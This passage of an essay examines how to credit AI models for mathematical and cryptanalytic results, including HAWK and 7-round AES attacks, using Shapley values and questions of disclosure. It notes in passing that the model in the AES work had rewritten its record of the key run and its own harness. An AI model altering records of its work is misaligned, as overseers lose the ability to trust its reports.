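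The six-line card for a paper by Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo records a closer collaboration. A model proved a first inequality outright. For a harder extension, Aletheia supplied an outline with the crucial ideas, and the two mathematicians worked out the details and found new, simpler proofs. A percentage could not convey this division of work.

The cards leave out failures and abandoned alternatives. The eigenweights project began with a special case from an internal benchmark that no model could solve at first. Lee and Seo gave their harder question to several models and found only Aletheia's answer useful. Feng and colleagues disclose both facts in their paper, but a reader who saw only the cards would think the model had succeeded every time.

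They suggest that when AI was essential to a result, the minimum might be to publish the most important raw prompts and the outputs that contain the new insights. Anthropic's AES release comes fairly close to this, although the model had rewritten its record of the key run. The HAWK release falls well short because it contains no prompts. This minimum is too low for a long project, because whoever selects the important prompts might leave out a short hint. Saarinen's few hundred prompts would not fit on a card, so he would have to publish the full log.

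### Why one percentage misleads

Suppose that a person working alone has no chance of finding a certain attack, a model working alone has a 10% chance, and the two together have a 60% chance. These figures are invented, because nobody has measured them for a real attack.

A party's counterfactual contribution is what would be lost without it. Without the person, the chance falls from 0.6 to 0.1, so the person accounts for 83% of it. Without the model, the chance falls to zero, so the model accounts for 100%. Both calculations are correct, but the percentages add up to 183%. Someone could promote the model by quoting only its 100%, or play it down by quoting only the person's 83%.

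In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley found a way to make the shares add up to the total. Each contributor's share, called the Shapley value, is the average increase in the chance of success when they join the project, taken over every order in which the contributors could join one at a time. If the person joins first, they add nothing and the model then adds 0.6. If the model joins first, it adds 0.1 and the person then adds 0.5.

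- Person: (0 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.25
- Model: (0.6 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.35

The shares add up to 0.6, of which the model has 58%. Shapley proved that this is the only method that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the whole, interchangeable contributors get equal shares, anyone who never adds anything gets nothing, and the shares from separate projects add together.

The calculated shares still depend on who counts as a possible contributor. Suppose that a colleague could have sent the same prompts, and that having both people is no better than having one. There are now six possible orders of joining, and the first person adds 0.5 in only one of them, when the model joins first and the colleague last. Their share falls to 0.5 ÷ 6, or about 0.08. The table shows this case, one in which a second model could have done the same work as the first, and one in which nobody could have found the attack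 without an earlier paper.

| Possible contributors | Person | Model | Third contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and model | 0.25 | 0.35 | None |
| A colleague who could send the same prompts | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| A second model that is just as good | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| An earlier paper that the attack depends on | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The model's work is the same in every row, but its share ranges from 0.13 to 0.43. In the second row, the colleague, who did nothing, gets the same share as the person who sent the prompts. The Shapley value measures what each contributor could have added, so it is useful for judging how replaceable they were but not for deciding whom to thank.

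The table also suggests how the two attacks differ. Many people could have written the published prompts for the AES attack, and perhaps a short program could have sent them, which raises the model's share. The HAWK attack depended on published work that pointed to the missing symmetry, and a rival model reportedly found a weaker attack at about the same time. Both facts lower the share of Anthropic's model. Putting numbers on either share would be false precision, because nobody knows how often the person alone, the model alone or the two together would have succeeded.

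### Credit and responsibility

Who gets credit for a result and who is responsible for its mistakes are separate questions. Feng and colleagues did not list Aletheia as an author, even where they thought a human with the same contribution would traditionally have been one. They reason that authors are accountable for everything in a paper, including the accuracy of its attributions, and that only people can take that responsibility. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* likewise names Nasr and Carlini as the researchers responsible for the AES work. They credit the model with the idea, but they would have to correct the attack if it turned out to be wrong.

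Alper and colleagues hold that credit and responsibility belong only to people. That is a sensible rule for author lists, because a model has no career to advance or reputation to lose. But it would be misleading as an account of how a result came about. If a model can't get credit for its ideas, an operator who sent it five encouraging messages might get the credit for all of those ideas. The declaration's rules on disclosure and attribution guard against this, so anyone who adopts its position on authorship should adopt those rules too.

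### What to ask about a result

To judge a claim of autonomy, a reader should first ask who chose the target and the question, and how much of the answer the question already contained. In the eigenweights paper, the model produced all the mathematics. But mathematicians had already defined the constants, calculated examples and noticed that a general formula was missing, which turned an open-ended subject into three precise requests.

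The next step is to find out what every prompt contained, because the number of prompts is a poor measure of human guidance. In July 2026 an OpenAI model proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem about networks, and OpenAI published the two-page prompt. Boldt has no doubt that experts who knew the problem's pitfalls wrote it. It also included instructions for several agents to pursue different approaches and for others to look for mistakes in their work. A single prompt can therefore contain more technical guidance than a long conversation. Even this release was incomplete, because OpenAI did not reveal the exact version of the model.

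Readers also need to know how many runs and targets failed. In the invented example, the model working alone succeeds in 10% of attempts, so a developer who ran it ten times would have a 65% chance of at least one success. If the developer published only a successful run, the person's share would appear to be zero instead of 0.25.

Even careful reports can mislead readers who overlook how many attempts there were. Google DeepMind's result on the First Proof questions, six accepted answers out of ten, combines the better answers from two runs with different versions of the underlying model. According to the majority of the experts, one run solved four questions and the other five. Feng and colleagues state this plainly. They also explain that they tried all 700 Erdős problems because people tend to report only successes, which gives an incomplete picture of what AI can do.

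Judging the model's share also requires knowing what earlier work supplied and who looked for it. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already solved one of the Erdős problems listed as open, though the paper's authors seemed not to know it. Another was nearly identical to a question in a 2012 selection test for China's International Mathematical Olympiad team. Feng and colleagues had searched the literature and consulted experts, but they still describe their classification as an upper bound on novelty. A claim deserves less confidence if the operator comes from another field and has checked it only with the model's help.

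Judging the model's share also requires knowing who verified the result and whether they changed it. A person who only accepts or rejects a finished attack contributes no ideas. If they explain what is wrong and the model then repairs it, they have given technical guidance, even if the developer calls this "verification". Ideally, the people who judge the result don't know who or what produced it. Boldt describes a second round of First Proof in June 2026 in which several independent experts assessed each answer in this way.

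Because of their incentives, companies are more likely to overstate the model's share of a result, and early-career researchers are more likely to understate it. Alper and colleagues warn that technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do. Feng and colleagues, who write for one such company, agree that promoters of AI have obvious reasons to exaggerate. They add that mathematicians may overstate AI's part in their own work because doing so attracts publicity. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) argues that if colleagues value a theorem less because AI helped to prove it, researchers who conceal the help will do better than those who admit it, and that people early in their careers have the most to lose.

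The most informative test of the model's share is whether it succeeds again without the person. Boldt compares this to chemistry, where researchers describe an experiment as fully as they can and accept that chance will affect the outcome. A model may answer differently each time, so the test requires several runs.

Feng and colleagues did something similar when they gave their published prompts to Gemini Deep Think, a system without Aletheia's harness. Deep Think solved eight of the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered meaningfully, using about twice as much computation per problem, but failed on all three eigenweights prompts. This experiment changed the system but kept the human input the same. Measuring the person's contribution would require running the same system without that input. Feng and colleagues could not exactly repeat one of their projects because the exchanges between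 people and models had been "too messy", and the same might be true of any heavily steered project.

The second round of First Proof showed that developers can rule out human help from the start. Its organisers published all the prompts and harnesses and guaranteed that nobody assisted the models. Four systems attempted ten problems and together produced acceptable solutions to seven.

### HAWK and AES stage by stage

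The table applies these questions to the two attacks. The first nine rows follow the stages of a cryptanalytic result, and the last four cover the evidence. In the AES column, "not disclosed" means the information is in neither Anthropic's post nor the released chain of thought.

| Stage or question | HAWK | AES |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Not disclosed, but HAWK was on a short public list | A researcher chose AES and later suggested seven rounds |
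| Posing the question | Wording not disclosed, but earlier researchers had published the central question | The researcher asked for an attack better than the best published ones |
| Knowing the literature | Agents reviewed published papers; who selected the papers is not disclosed | Agents had a table of the best published attacks; who compiled it is not disclosed |
| Having the key idea | Two agents, according to Anthropic | One agent found the ratio and later agents turned it into an attack |
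| Persisting | One agent continued after another gave up; whether the operator intervened is not disclosed | The researcher rejected easier goals and a change of cipher |
| Implementing | Agents wrote a program for the whole attack, with advice on software libraries | The model found faster ways to compute the fingerprint |
| Verifying | The agents' program, the authors and HAWK's designers | Two researchers over nearly a month, with a model running their experiments |
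| Crediting earlier work | The authors, with advice from HAWK's designers | The paper credits earlier attacks; who traced the sources is not disclosed |
| Writing up | Partly AI-assisted, then reviewed and edited by the authors | The researchers prepared the paper; any help from a model is not disclosed |
| Human messages | Not disclosed, apart from a summary | Five quoted, one with words missing; the author of the agent's brief is not disclosed |
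| Failed runs and other targets | Not disclosed | Some early failures quoted; the total is not disclosed |
| Runs without the person | None reported | No controlled comparison reported |
| Main source for the process | Anthropic, which sells access to its models | Anthropic, which sells access to its models |

The HAWK attack is well documented, and anyone can run the program. Nearly all the gaps in the record concern what people did before and during the search. Anthropic disclosed much more about the people involved in the AES attack, but that result is harder to check and the later runs are missing. More openness about one attack doesn't make up for the lack of it in the other.

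### Was the HAWK attack autonomous?

The best argument for crediting the model is that it appears to have supplied the mathematics. According to Anthropic, the operator was not a specialist in lattices and only managed the project, and even the disagreement over the key idea was between agents. Straznickas and Weis could have claimed credit for more of the mathematics, and authors rarely understate their part in a discovery, although employees of the company that makes the model have less reason than most to emphasise theirs.

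The best argument against crediting the result to the model alone is that, by Anthropic's own account, it received "occasional human guidance and nontechnical direction". If the guidance was separate from the nontechnical direction, some of it may have been technical, and nobody outside Anthropic can check this without the prompts. The model also started from a question that van Gent and Pulles had already narrowed down. Even so, Leiden University reports that Claude's contribution impressed both Ducas and van Gent.

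The missing prompts are a stronger reason to doubt the model's independence than its use of earlier research, since human cryptanalysts also build on published work and are still considered to have worked independently. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the attack belongs at level A if Anthropic's summary is accurate and complete, and at level C if the operator supplied an idea that the attack needed. The evidence favours level A but does not establish it.

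### Was the AES attack autonomous?

Here the argument in favour is stronger, because readers can examine some of the human input. The published messages contain no cryptography, and even the instruction to look for new ideas was in a harness the model had rewritten. Nasr and Carlini are unlikely to have supplied the central idea, because they had to learn much of the relevant cryptography to check the result.

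However, the model was twice ready to abandon the problem. A human researcher who needed a supervisor to prevent this would not normally describe the work as fully independent. People also chose the target, paid for the search, decided when to stop it and turned the model's claim into a result that others could trust. The case for the model's independence is weaker still because it is not known who wrote the agent's brief, which may have contained technical guidance.

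These objections weaken Anthropic's phrase "fully autonomous" more than they weaken the case for crediting the model with the discovery. Except for the objection about the brief, they concern the choice of goal, persistence and checking, none of which provided the Möbius Bridge. The published evidence better supports saying that the model found the attack after a person set the goal and kept it from stopping.
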